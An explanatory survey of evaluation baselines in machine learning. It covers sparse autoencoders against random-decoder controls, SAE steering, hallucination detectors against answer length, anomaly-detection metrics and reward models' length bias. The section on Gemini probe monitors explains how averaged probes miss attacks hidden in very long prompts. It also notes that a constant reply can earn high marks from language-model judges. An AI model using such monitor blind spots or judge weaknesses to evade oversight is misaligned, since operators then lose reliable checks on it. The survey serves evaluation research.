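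The researchers chose the limit of 0.8 partly because ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting point early in training. After 10% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.82, close to its final 0.86, although its directions had moved little. This supports their view that SAEs learn much of what they need for reconstruction through small changes. It also means that the soft-frozen decoder resembles that of an ordinary SAE early in training, so similar scores are less surprising than they would be for a random decoder.

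### A test with known features

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. Some directions were common and others extremely rare, as seems to be the case in language models. They then trained SAEs that also had 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

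A BatchTopK SAE recovered 297 true features (9%) and a JumpReLU SAE recovered 225 (7%), although both had an explained variance of 0.71. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an SAE has found the true features.

The features the SAEs recovered were almost all among the most frequent. With the experiment's range of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the dictionary. Frequency doesn't fully explain the result, though, because when the researchers made all features equally common, the same two types of SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200, with an explained variance of 0.67.

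The simpler TopK SAE recovered the true features better than the other three designs tested, which found only 7% to 9%, so such low figures are not typical of all SAEs. Even 7% is far better than chance, because a random direction in 100 dimensions almost never has a cosine above 0.8 with a given feature.

TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with more structured correlations between features. The average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest match in the SAE was 0.64 for TopK, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for three other designs with the same setting for the number of active features.

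On Gemma-2-2B, however, frozen versions of the TopK SAE came about as close to the trained one as frozen versions of the other designs did to theirs. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simplified data. Alternatively, TopK may find better features in language models but the standard scores do not reflect this. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the true features in real activations are unknown and so we cannot count how many an SAE recovers.

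### What a tie can mean

When a component with random parts scores as well as a trained one, the trained component may have learned nothing useful, or the metric may not measure what it learned. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a case where they know from other evidence that a difference exists. The dispute over gene perturbation models was about the same problem.

In the experiment on random transformers, the trained transformer predicts text well and the random one very badly, so the trained model has learned something that the random one has not. An interpretability score that is the same for both must not be measuring that difference. Heap and colleagues cite a study that gives some support for this reading, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. They caution, however, that board games differ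 greatly from language.

The results for the frozen SAEs are harder to interpret. There is no independent evidence that the fully trained SAE found the language model's true features, so the small differences between it and the frozen SAEs could reflect a poor SAE, a poor metric or both. Training did achieve something, since the fully trained SAE has better reconstruction and wins in most of the significance tests. But a high interpretability score offers little reassurance to someone relying on a feature's label if a partly random SAE can score nearly as high.

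Both research groups moved towards blaming the metrics as they revised their papers. Heap and colleagues originally titled theirs *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which suggests a fault in the method. They renamed the version presented at ICLR 2026 *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and wrote in its conclusion that the result does not imply that SAEs trained on real models fail to learn meaningful features.

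In the February 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that SAEs "fail at their core task" and do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the revised abstract for the ICML 2026 version, they report poor recovery of true features for only three of four SAE designs, and conclude that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The three headline comparisons are the same in both abstracts, so the main change is in what the researchers think a tie between SAEs and frozen baselines proves. They now offer the baselines as a routine check for new SAE designs, and recommend reading the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass-or-fail verdict.

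### Steering with SAEs and with simpler methods

An SAE could also be useful without finding a model's true features, for example in steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with simpler ways of making Gemma-2 models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

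score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing the concept into an answer that no longer makes sense.

One simple baseline was a prompt that told the model to include the concept. Another, difference-in-means, subtracted the average activation on 72 texts without the concept from the average on 72 texts with it, then added the resulting vector to the model's activations. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means at both steering and detecting concepts in text.

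These baselines had an advantage, because difference-in-means learns from labelled examples of each concept, while an SAE trains without labels. But Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of the SAEs' features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. The SAEs' weaker results could come from either the feature directions or the labels. A label usually describes the texts that activate a feature, and amplifying that feature may make the model write a different kind of text.

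Two replies suggest that choosing the wrong features caused much of the problem. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that scores nearly tripled after filtering out features with little influence on the model's output. SAEs then scored highest among the methods that work on activations in one layer, and reached 90.7% of the best method's score in another. Filtering does not explain the whole increase. The replication scored higher than the original even without filtering, possibly because of different instructions or an unstable judge.

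In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the feature labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag but rarely on others. They then discarded features with little influence on the output, kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, and tuned the steering strength separately for each pair. SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

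Prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen say this baseline can seem unfair because developers had trained the model to follow instructions, but they accept that it is the important comparison for most practical purposes.

Their result shows that SAE dictionaries contain good steering directions, which the original test had largely missed. It does not show that an SAE can steer towards any concept, since the method chose concepts for which it had already found a promising feature. Using labelled posts also removes part of the SAE's advantage of needing no labels. Researchers could measure what the learned directions contribute by running the same selection on an SAE with a frozen random decoder and comparing the steering scores. Some of its many random directions might pass the filters by chance, as some random features did in sparse probing.

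## Monitors compared with answer length and random alarms

Someone has to act on a monitor's alarms by reading the conversation, blocking the request or running a check that takes more compute. Operators therefore limit the number of alarms, and the simplest baseline raises the same number at random.

### The random-alarm floor

A monitor that flags a random share *q* of all cases is as likely to flag a bad case as a good one. On average, it therefore catches a share *q* of the bad cases, and its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) equals the base rate.

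For example, a service has 100,000 conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and its reviewers can read 1,000. The alarm budget is then 1%:

| Monitor | Harmful conversations caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 1 | 0.1% |
| Learned monitor | 40 | 4% |
| Perfect monitor | 100 | 10% |

In this invented example, 96% of the learned monitor's alarms are false, yet it finds 40 times as many harmful conversations as random alarms would. Even a perfect monitor would have a precision of only 10%, because the reviewers read ten times as many conversations as there are harmful ones. If 5,000 conversations were harmful, a perfect monitor with the same review budget could catch only 20% of them. Hit rate and precision therefore mean little without the base rate and the review budget.

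Random alarms that catch one harmful conversation a day on average will, by chance, catch three or more on about 8% of days. A monitor that finds three in one day's traffic may therefore be no better than random alarms.

AUROC is a poor guide to performance when only a small share of cases can be flagged, because it averages over all thresholds, including those that would flag half the traffic. If the scores of harmful and harmless cases are normally distributed with equal variance, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 catches about 30% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.75 catches about 8.5%. Random alarms would catch 1%, so the second monitor is much closer to random than its AUROC suggests.

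### Answer length as a hallucination detector

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares six published or newly proposed hallucination detectors with the length of the model's answers. The questions came from NQ-Open (3,610 questions that people typed into Google), TriviaQA (3,842 trivia questions) and SQuAD (4,150 longer questions). Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each answered every question once with low randomness, and the researchers marked these answers as right or wrong. Each model then gave ten more answers per question with higher randomness, for the detectors that compare several answers.

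The best known of these detectors is semantic entropy. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten different ones give log 10, or 2.3. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. Length-normalised entropy does a similar calculation without grouping by meaning, and perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own answer. Eigenscore, LogDet and eRank measure how widely the model's activations spread out.

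The three length baselines, which need no such calculation, are the number of tokens in a single answer, the average length of the sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those lengths.

Most earlier evaluations had used ROUGE-L to decide which answers were hallucinations. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words in that sequence, and recall is the share of the reference's words. The final score combines the two:

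F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with an F1 score below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. One reference answer was "1813", and the model wrote "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of its twelve words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15. The correct answer is therefore labeled a hallucination.

When the reference is a single word, an answer of *n* words that contains it scores 2/(*n* + 1). This is below 0.3 when *n* is six or more, so every correct answer of that length is mislabeled. Short false answers, however, can pass. For example, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

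A detector that measures length can therefore predict ROUGE labels without detecting any falsehood. When the prompt gave Mistral no example answers, ROUGE labeled only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers correct, while GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, labeled 39.0% correct. The length of a single answer predicted the ROUGE labels with an AUROC of 0.934, higher than any of the six detectors, but predicted the judge's labels with an AUROC of 0.634.

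The researchers had nearly made this mistake with their own proposal, eRank. It looked promising under ROUGE, with an AUROC of 0.925 in the same test, but dropped to 0.678 under the judge's labels. They now present it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead the development of new methods. In another experiment, they duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers. The AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions, although the answers contained no new information.

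### What remains under better labels

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, for prompts that included five example answers:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.738 | 0.759 | 0.754 | 0.659 |
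| Eigenscore | 0.761 | 0.746 | 0.760 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.707 | 0.678 | 0.830 | 0.697 |
| LogDet | 0.659 | 0.648 | 0.679 | 0.641 |
| Length of one answer | 0.692 | 0.671 | 0.865 | 0.693 |
| Average length | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.821 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of length | 0.755 | 0.751 | 0.634 | 0.610 |

Length is still a strong baseline under the judge's labels. Average length beat five of the six detectors on Mistral, and the standard deviation of length beat three on Llama. But the best length statistic differs between the models, and choosing it after seeing the results favours the baseline.

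The abstract's claim that length can rival complex detectors holds better for some detectors than for others. Semantic entropy had a higher average than length in both columns of judge labels. With example answers in the prompt, the best length statistic achieved about 92% of semantic entropy's gain over chance, for example (0.713 − 0.5)/(0.732 − 0.5) on Mistral. Without them, the share was about 69%, with average length scoring 0.680 and 0.645 against 0.760 and 0.712 for semantic entropy. Across all twelve combinations of model, dataset and prompt, semantic entropy beat every length statistic in ten, tied in one and lost in one, by 0.007. With about 4,000 questions per dataset, an AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so that loss is well within the noise.

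The judge's labels have weaknesses too. Three people checked them by marking 200 of Mistral's answers, and they agreed with the judge far more than with ROUGE (0.723 against 0.142). But the researchers had deliberately picked answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so the result only shows which method people usually agree with when the two differ. It doesn't show how accurate either method is on ordinary answers.

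The judge's labels also count refusals as hallucinations. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in NQ-Open, and a refusal is usually longer than a name or a date. Some of the length signal may therefore come from refusals, but they cannot explain much of the result for Mistral, which refused only 117 questions. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that false answers are also longer because models add detail to keep them coherent and because one mistake leads to others.

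Some detectors' scores correlate strongly with answer length. For Eigenscore, the correlation was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Testing the detectors on answers of equal length would show how much information each one adds beyond length.

A detector that clearly beats length may still do no better than random alarms on a large class of errors. Semantic entropy and similar methods rely on disagreement between sampled answers, so they should miss errors that the model repeats. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) sampled three answers per question from four models on three datasets and divided the wrong answers into those that mostly repeated and those that varied. Disagreement separated the varying errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but the repeated errors with AUROCs of only 0.34 to 0.55.

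The overall AUROC is an average over the two groups, weighted by their size. For one model on TriviaQA, 77.4% of the errors repeated:

0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 = 0.61

The detector's AUROC was only 0.61 because it was very good on a quarter of the errors and useless on the rest. Part of this contrast is circular, because Darshan and colleagues sorted the errors by nearly the same measure of agreement that they then tested. They repeated the test with two measures that did not reuse that calculation, the variation in wording and in meaning across whole responses. The gap between the two groups of errors shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve settings.

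Some detectors based on activations respond to flaws other than false facts. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) wrote artificial answers with one kind of flaw at a time and fed them to Llama-3.1-8B. Across three subject areas combined, three geometric measures detected answers to the wrong question with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.96, but large factual errors with only 0.56 to 0.60. One measure detected incoherent answers perfectly. The researchers had made those answers by repeating the response with different numbers, so a word count would probably have detected them too, but they did not include a length baseline.

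The low scores for factual errors came partly from mixing subjects, whose typical values differ. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with copies whose number they had changed slightly. AUROCs for the smallest factual errors then rose to between 0.89 and 0.96, so the activations contained information about correctness that the raw measures hid.

### Random scores in anomaly detection

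In time-series anomaly detection, the scoring rule favoured a simple baseline, as the labels did in hallucination detection. Anomaly detectors look for unusual stretches in a sequence of measurements, such as spacecraft signals or the load on a web server. For years, researchers applied point adjustment before calculating F1, which meant counting every time step of an anomaly as detected if the detector flagged at least one. They reasoned that an operator needs only one warning to start investigating.

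Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* that random scores can look like the state of the art under point adjustment. A detector that raises an alarm at a random 2% of time steps misses every step of a 100-step anomaly with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so it hits at least one step 87% of the time. Point adjustment then counts every step of that anomaly as detected, which gives a recall of 87% although the detector flagged only 2% of the anomalous steps.

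The adjustment also raises precision. If 5% of all steps are anomalous, the adjusted hits make up 0.867 × 0.05, or 4.3% of all steps, and false alarms make up 0.02 × 0.95, or 1.9%. Precision is then 4.3/(4.3 + 1.9), or about 70%, and F1 is about 0.77. Without the adjustment, precision is 5%, recall is 2% and F1 is 0.03. Random alarms score even higher when anomalies are longer. For anomalies of 500 steps, random alarms at 0.5% of steps reach an adjusted F1 of about 0.91.

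The same thing happened on real data. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) summarises the results, reporting that random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most of the benchmark datasets and the lowest ordinary F1.

The reason for the adjustment was sound, since one warning per anomaly may well be enough, but the adjustment should not have been allowed to increase precision. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) points out that calculating precision before the adjustment would avoid the problem. In the 100-step example, precision would stay at 5% and F1 would be 0.09, about what a detector would get by raising an alarm at every step. Kim and colleagues proposed giving credit for a whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of it. With K at 20, a random alarm that fires on 2% of steps would need to flag 20 steps of a 100-step anomaly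 to get credit, but on average it would flag only two.

Researchers have since adopted other metrics, and *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven of them with detectors that had no skill. Lyu counted how often such a detector scored within 10% of the best of six real ones on the 250 series of the UCR Anomaly Archive. With a single attempt, this happened on at most 11% of the series under any of the new metrics, so they were a clear improvement.

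Someone who tries many random detectors and reports only the best can do well on some metrics. With the best of 41 attempts, the share of series on which random detectors did well rose to 98% for affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms near an anomaly, and to 60% for ordinary AUROC. The share was only 8% for the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over different levels of recall.

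AUROC is vulnerable to luck because each series contains a single short anomaly. Some of the random detectors drift slowly up and down, so their scores tend to be high or low throughout the anomaly, and their AUROC can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. If all values were equally likely, the best of ten attempts would average 10/11, or 0.91. Luck matters less for the precision-recall curve, where random scores stay near the base rate, typically 0.34% in this archive. Lyu's results come from a single-author preprint, and the six real detectors are conventional methods. Stronger methods might beat them, which would make the random detectors look less competitive.

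Recent papers have moved away from point adjustment. *RATFM* (2025) leaves out adjusted F1 because it often gives unrealistically high recall. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) ranks its baselines by VUS-PR, a version of the area under the precision-recall curve that also credits near misses, and reports the other metrics too. The tolerance for near misses can still make mediocre detectors look good. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes setting the tolerance separately for each detection, at the value that gives the largest gain over a random baseline.

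A careless setting can also bring back the old problem in newer metrics. *GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) shows that if the user sets range-based recall to reward overlap alone, any detector that flags any part of every anomaly gets a perfect score.

### Comparing monitors at equal cost

A monitor that performs only as well as another may still be the better choice if it uses fewer resources, as with the timer that replaced the robot's stall monitor. Researchers can compare monitors' error at equal resource use, or their resource use at equal error.

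*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One is to ask another language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, whether each request is malicious. The other is a probe on the monitored model's activations, which costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, because a few malicious sentences barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Taking the highest score instead catches such attacks but can cause false alarms, because each additional token is another chance to trigger one. Random alarms find long anomalies for the same reason. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger one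 59% of the time. The researchers selected a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

They measured performance on nine test sets with a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, because attacks are rare and users dislike unnecessary blocks. False alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity had a weight of 2. The paper states a weight of 5 for missed attacks, but its published results fit a weight of 2.

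| Monitor | Weighted error | Short attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 8.58% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 16.01% | 0.2% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 8.58% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 11.37% | 0.7% |
| Linear probe | 6.18% | 13.69% | 1.05% |
| No alarms at all | 8.8% | 100% | 0% |

The last row is a trivial baseline that follows from the weights. A monitor that never raises an alarm misses everything in the five attack sets and makes no other errors, so its weighted error is

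(5 × 2 × 100%) / (2 × 50 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 2) = 8.8%

Random alarms would do worse than this, because false alarms count much more than misses. Two of the study's probe designs also did worse, with errors of 22% and 38%, mainly because they flagged 44% and 82% of long harmless requests.

Flash and the selected probe missed the same share of short attacks, so their false alarms can be compared directly. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. In a million short requests, both would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks, but Flash would raise about 3,000 false alarms and the probe about 7,000. Flash is more accurate here, and the probe's extra alarms create more work if someone has to deal with them, but running Flash on a million requests costs far more than running the probe.

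Kramár and colleagues write that one probe outperforms all the language models, but in their results table that probe has an error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash and Pro. They warn that the error bars are wide and overlap, so the data do not show which monitor is best, and they did not test for equivalence. Tuning favoured the probes. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, kept the probe that did best on validation data, and set its alarm threshold to minimise the weighted error. The language models answered only yes or no, so the researchers could not adjust their thresholds in the same way, but they did try eight other prompts, without much improvement.

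They also combined the two kinds of monitor in a cascade, which uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the uncertain cases to a language model. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash alone.

The floor for a cascade, as for a router, is a random choice of the same share of requests. Sending a random 8% to Flash and leaving the rest to the probe would give an error of

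0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%

The cascade's error was below 2.04%, so the probe's uncertainty helped identify which requests to send to Flash. Spending the same money on Flash alone, by checking a random 8% of requests and ignoring the others, would give an error of about 8.2%. The cascade also cost less and had a lower error than running Flash on every request. Although Flash is the more accurate monitor, the probe must therefore be right on some requests that Flash gets wrong.

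The size of this advantage is uncertain. Most points on the cost curves have overlapping error bars, and the researchers found the lowest point of each curve on the test data, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. They also did not test a word-count classifier, which is a natural comparison because it would need about as little compute as a probe. Word counts came close to some of the probes for harmful prompts, but they might do badly here because the test includes harmless questions that experts chose to resemble attacks.

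Nobody has run the corresponding test on answer length and semantic entropy. Once the model has answered, measuring length takes almost no extra computation, while semantic entropy requires generating ten more answers. On Mistral, with example answers in the prompt, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 and average length had 0.71. If the two made independent errors and their scores followed bell curves, a combination could reach about 0.80. If semantic entropy already captured everything that length measures, the combination would stay at 0.73. A cascade could also use the length of the first answer to decide when to generate the ten extra answers. The baseline would generate them for the same number of randomly chosen questions.

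## Reward models as judges of answers

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number meant to be higher for better answers. Developers use these scores to train language models, pick the best of several answers, and filter training data. Answer length, which rivalled some hallucination detectors, is also the usual trivial baseline for reward models, because people often choose the longer of two answers.

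### Training on pairs

Each training example contains a prompt *x* and two answers, one that an annotator chose, *y*⁺, and one that the annotator rejected, *y*⁻. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between their scores into the probability that the annotator would choose *y*⁺:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))

Training reduces the average of −log *p*. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, *p* is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, *p* is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

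Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%. *RMB* (2024) also uses a stricter measure that counts a success only if the best answer outscores every other answer in a list, so random guessing would get 25% on lists of four.

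A reward model's high accuracy on a benchmark may not carry over to training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training the reward model scores answers from the model being trained, which can differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

### Preferring the longer answer

Suppose annotators chose the longer answer in 62% of test pairs, and a reward model is 70% accurate on those pairs. The model closes 40% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy, (70 − 50)/(100 − 50), but only 21% of the gap between the rule "prefer the longer answer" and perfect accuracy, (70 − 62)/(100 − 62).

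*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds of figure for three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions, Stack contains pairs of answers from Stack Exchange ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote one answer to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
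| Prefer the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Gap to perfect closed, from chance | 23% | 40% | 60% |
| Gap to perfect closed, from the length rule | 13% | 26% | 46% |

The reward models beat the length rule on all three datasets, but on WebGPT the rule achieves half of the reward model's improvement over a coin flip.

A reward model that beats the rule may still rely on length. In the invented example, one model might be right on 70% of pairs whether the longer or the shorter answer won. Another might be right on 90% of the pairs the longer answer won and 37% of the others. Both would be right on 70% of pairs overall, but the second would do worse than a coin flip on pairs the shorter answer won.

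A length-balanced test set can distinguish the two models. At each difference in length, the longer answer won in half of the pairs, so the length rule scores 50%. The first model would still score 70%, and the second about 64%. The balanced score measures how well a model judges answers apart from their length. It does not replace the ordinary score, because a longer answer may contain more information, so length can be a legitimate sign of quality.

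Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data in this way. On Stack, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, which is still well above chance, so the model had learned something besides length. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing also discards training pairs, which may account for part of both drops.

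Another simple baseline is a linear model on word counts, trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss. It could learn, for example, that annotators reject answers containing "sorry". Reworded answers would be a useful test, because a reward model that understands the text should cope better with unfamiliar words than this baseline does. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) found that reward models that compute the score from a language model's internal representations coped better with changes in wording than those that use the probabilities the language model gives to each token.

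### Hiding the prompt

A prompt-blind reward model is given only the answers. It can learn that annotators like clear, detailed or confident writing, but not whether an answer fits the question. If it is as accurate as an ordinary reward model on the test pairs, that accuracy doesn't require reading the prompt.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tried something close to this. They had language models write several solutions to each mathematics problem and kept the solution with the highest reward. Then they repeated the selection with the question removed from the reward model's input, and again with a question that belonged to another solution. An outcome reward model scores a solution as a whole, while a process reward model, or step-by-step verifier, scores each step. The table gives average accuracy on four test sets:

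| Solutions and reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 1.5B process model | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| 8 from Llama-3.2-1B, 8B outcome model | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| 8 from Llama-3.2-1B, 8B process model | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the reward models kept 71% to 81% of their gain over no selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, and they describe the effect of removing the question as "minor". But the outcome model lost 3 points of its 10.4-point gain, which is more than a minor effect. With the wrong question, both Llama reward models did slightly worse than no selection, so they must have been using the question when they had it.

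A likely explanation is that a written solution repeats much of the problem, including its numbers. Removing the question then takes away little information, while a wrong question contradicts the solution. Other kinds of prompt may be harder to reconstruct from the answer.

These reward models had also been trained with questions, so inputs without them were unlike the training data. A model trained without questions might do better, in which case the table understates how well a prompt-blind baseline can perform.

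Some training methods are designed to make reward models use the prompt more. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) splits the reward into a part that depends only on the answer and a part that also depends on the prompt, and uses the first part to prioritise training examples. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a training signal based on how well the prompt's intent can be recovered from the answer. Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs, rose from 83.22% to 86.83%, or about a fifth fewer errors.

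Singhal and colleagues used a simpler method, adding pairs in which the better answer was one that annotators had rejected for the prompt and the worse answer was one they had chosen for a different prompt. A model that ignores the prompt would tend to get these pairs wrong, because the answer to the other prompt is usually better written. On WebGPT, the extra pairs cut the correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose by a point.

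Reward models may not need the whole answer. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that cutting the training answers to 50% or 40% of their tokens barely changed accuracy on RewardBench. This suggests that much of what the models learn appears early in an answer. However, cutting two answers by the same proportion leaves the longer one longer, so the experiment does not remove length as a cue.

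### Separating style from content

RM-Bench, a set of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety, deliberately varies style. A language model rewrites the right and wrong answers to each prompt so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, the styles match in the three Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three Hard ones.

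A rule that always prefers the more elaborate style would score 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and, by guessing, 50% on Normal, for an overall average of 50%. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reproduces results for a range of published reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 88.9% on Easy, 71.9% on Normal and 42.1% on Hard, the last of which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Its Normal score shows that it could often recognise the right answer, but style frequently outweighed this on Hard.

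A later model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 40 million preference pairs, scored 97.6%, 96.9% and 93.5%. No rule based on length or formatting could achieve these scores, so reward models can learn to judge content even when style favors the worse answer.

RewardBench 2 uses new prompts written by people. In most of its tests, the reward model must pick the one good answer from four, so guessing scores 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, but the lower chance level could explain part of that drop. A model that closes 80% of the gap between chance and a perfect score would get 90% on pairs, as in the original, and 85% with four answers.

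Surface features other than length and formatting can also affect a reward model's scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour answers written by the language model they were built from. To separate this bias from differences in answer quality, the study compared how different reward models scored the same answers. Reward models built on Llama, for example, gave relatively higher scores to Llama's answers than other reward models did. A length-balanced test set would not remove this bias.

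### Length as the whole reward

Singhal and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning needs a learned reward. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models with PPO, an algorithm that raises the average reward while penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. Training with the learned reward made answers longer on all three datasets, most of all on WebGPT, where the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

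One way to estimate how much of the increase in reward came from length is to compare answers of similar length from before and after training. In this comparison, only 2% of the increase remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT and Stack estimates are uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty, which kept WebGPT answers closer to their original length, 15% of the increase on WebGPT remained.

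They then replaced the learned reward with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly the target length gets 1, whatever it contains. Another baseline involved no further training and simply picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the starting model, according to language models simulating human annotators:

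| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Across the three datasets, each reward gained a total of 29 points above the 50% that a tie would give. The length reward therefore reproduced the whole gain on average, and 75% of it on WebGPT. Each figure comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about two points, so differences of one or two points mean little. Singhal and colleagues did not test for equivalence.

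The judges may have favored long answers, which would explain part of the result. Language-model judges can be a poor measure of quality, and Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that giving the same reply to every prompt could win high marks from them. But a preference for length cannot explain the whole result. On WebGPT, answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight sampled answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%.

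Training on length must therefore have changed something else about the answers. When the researchers removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the length reward's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. They suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

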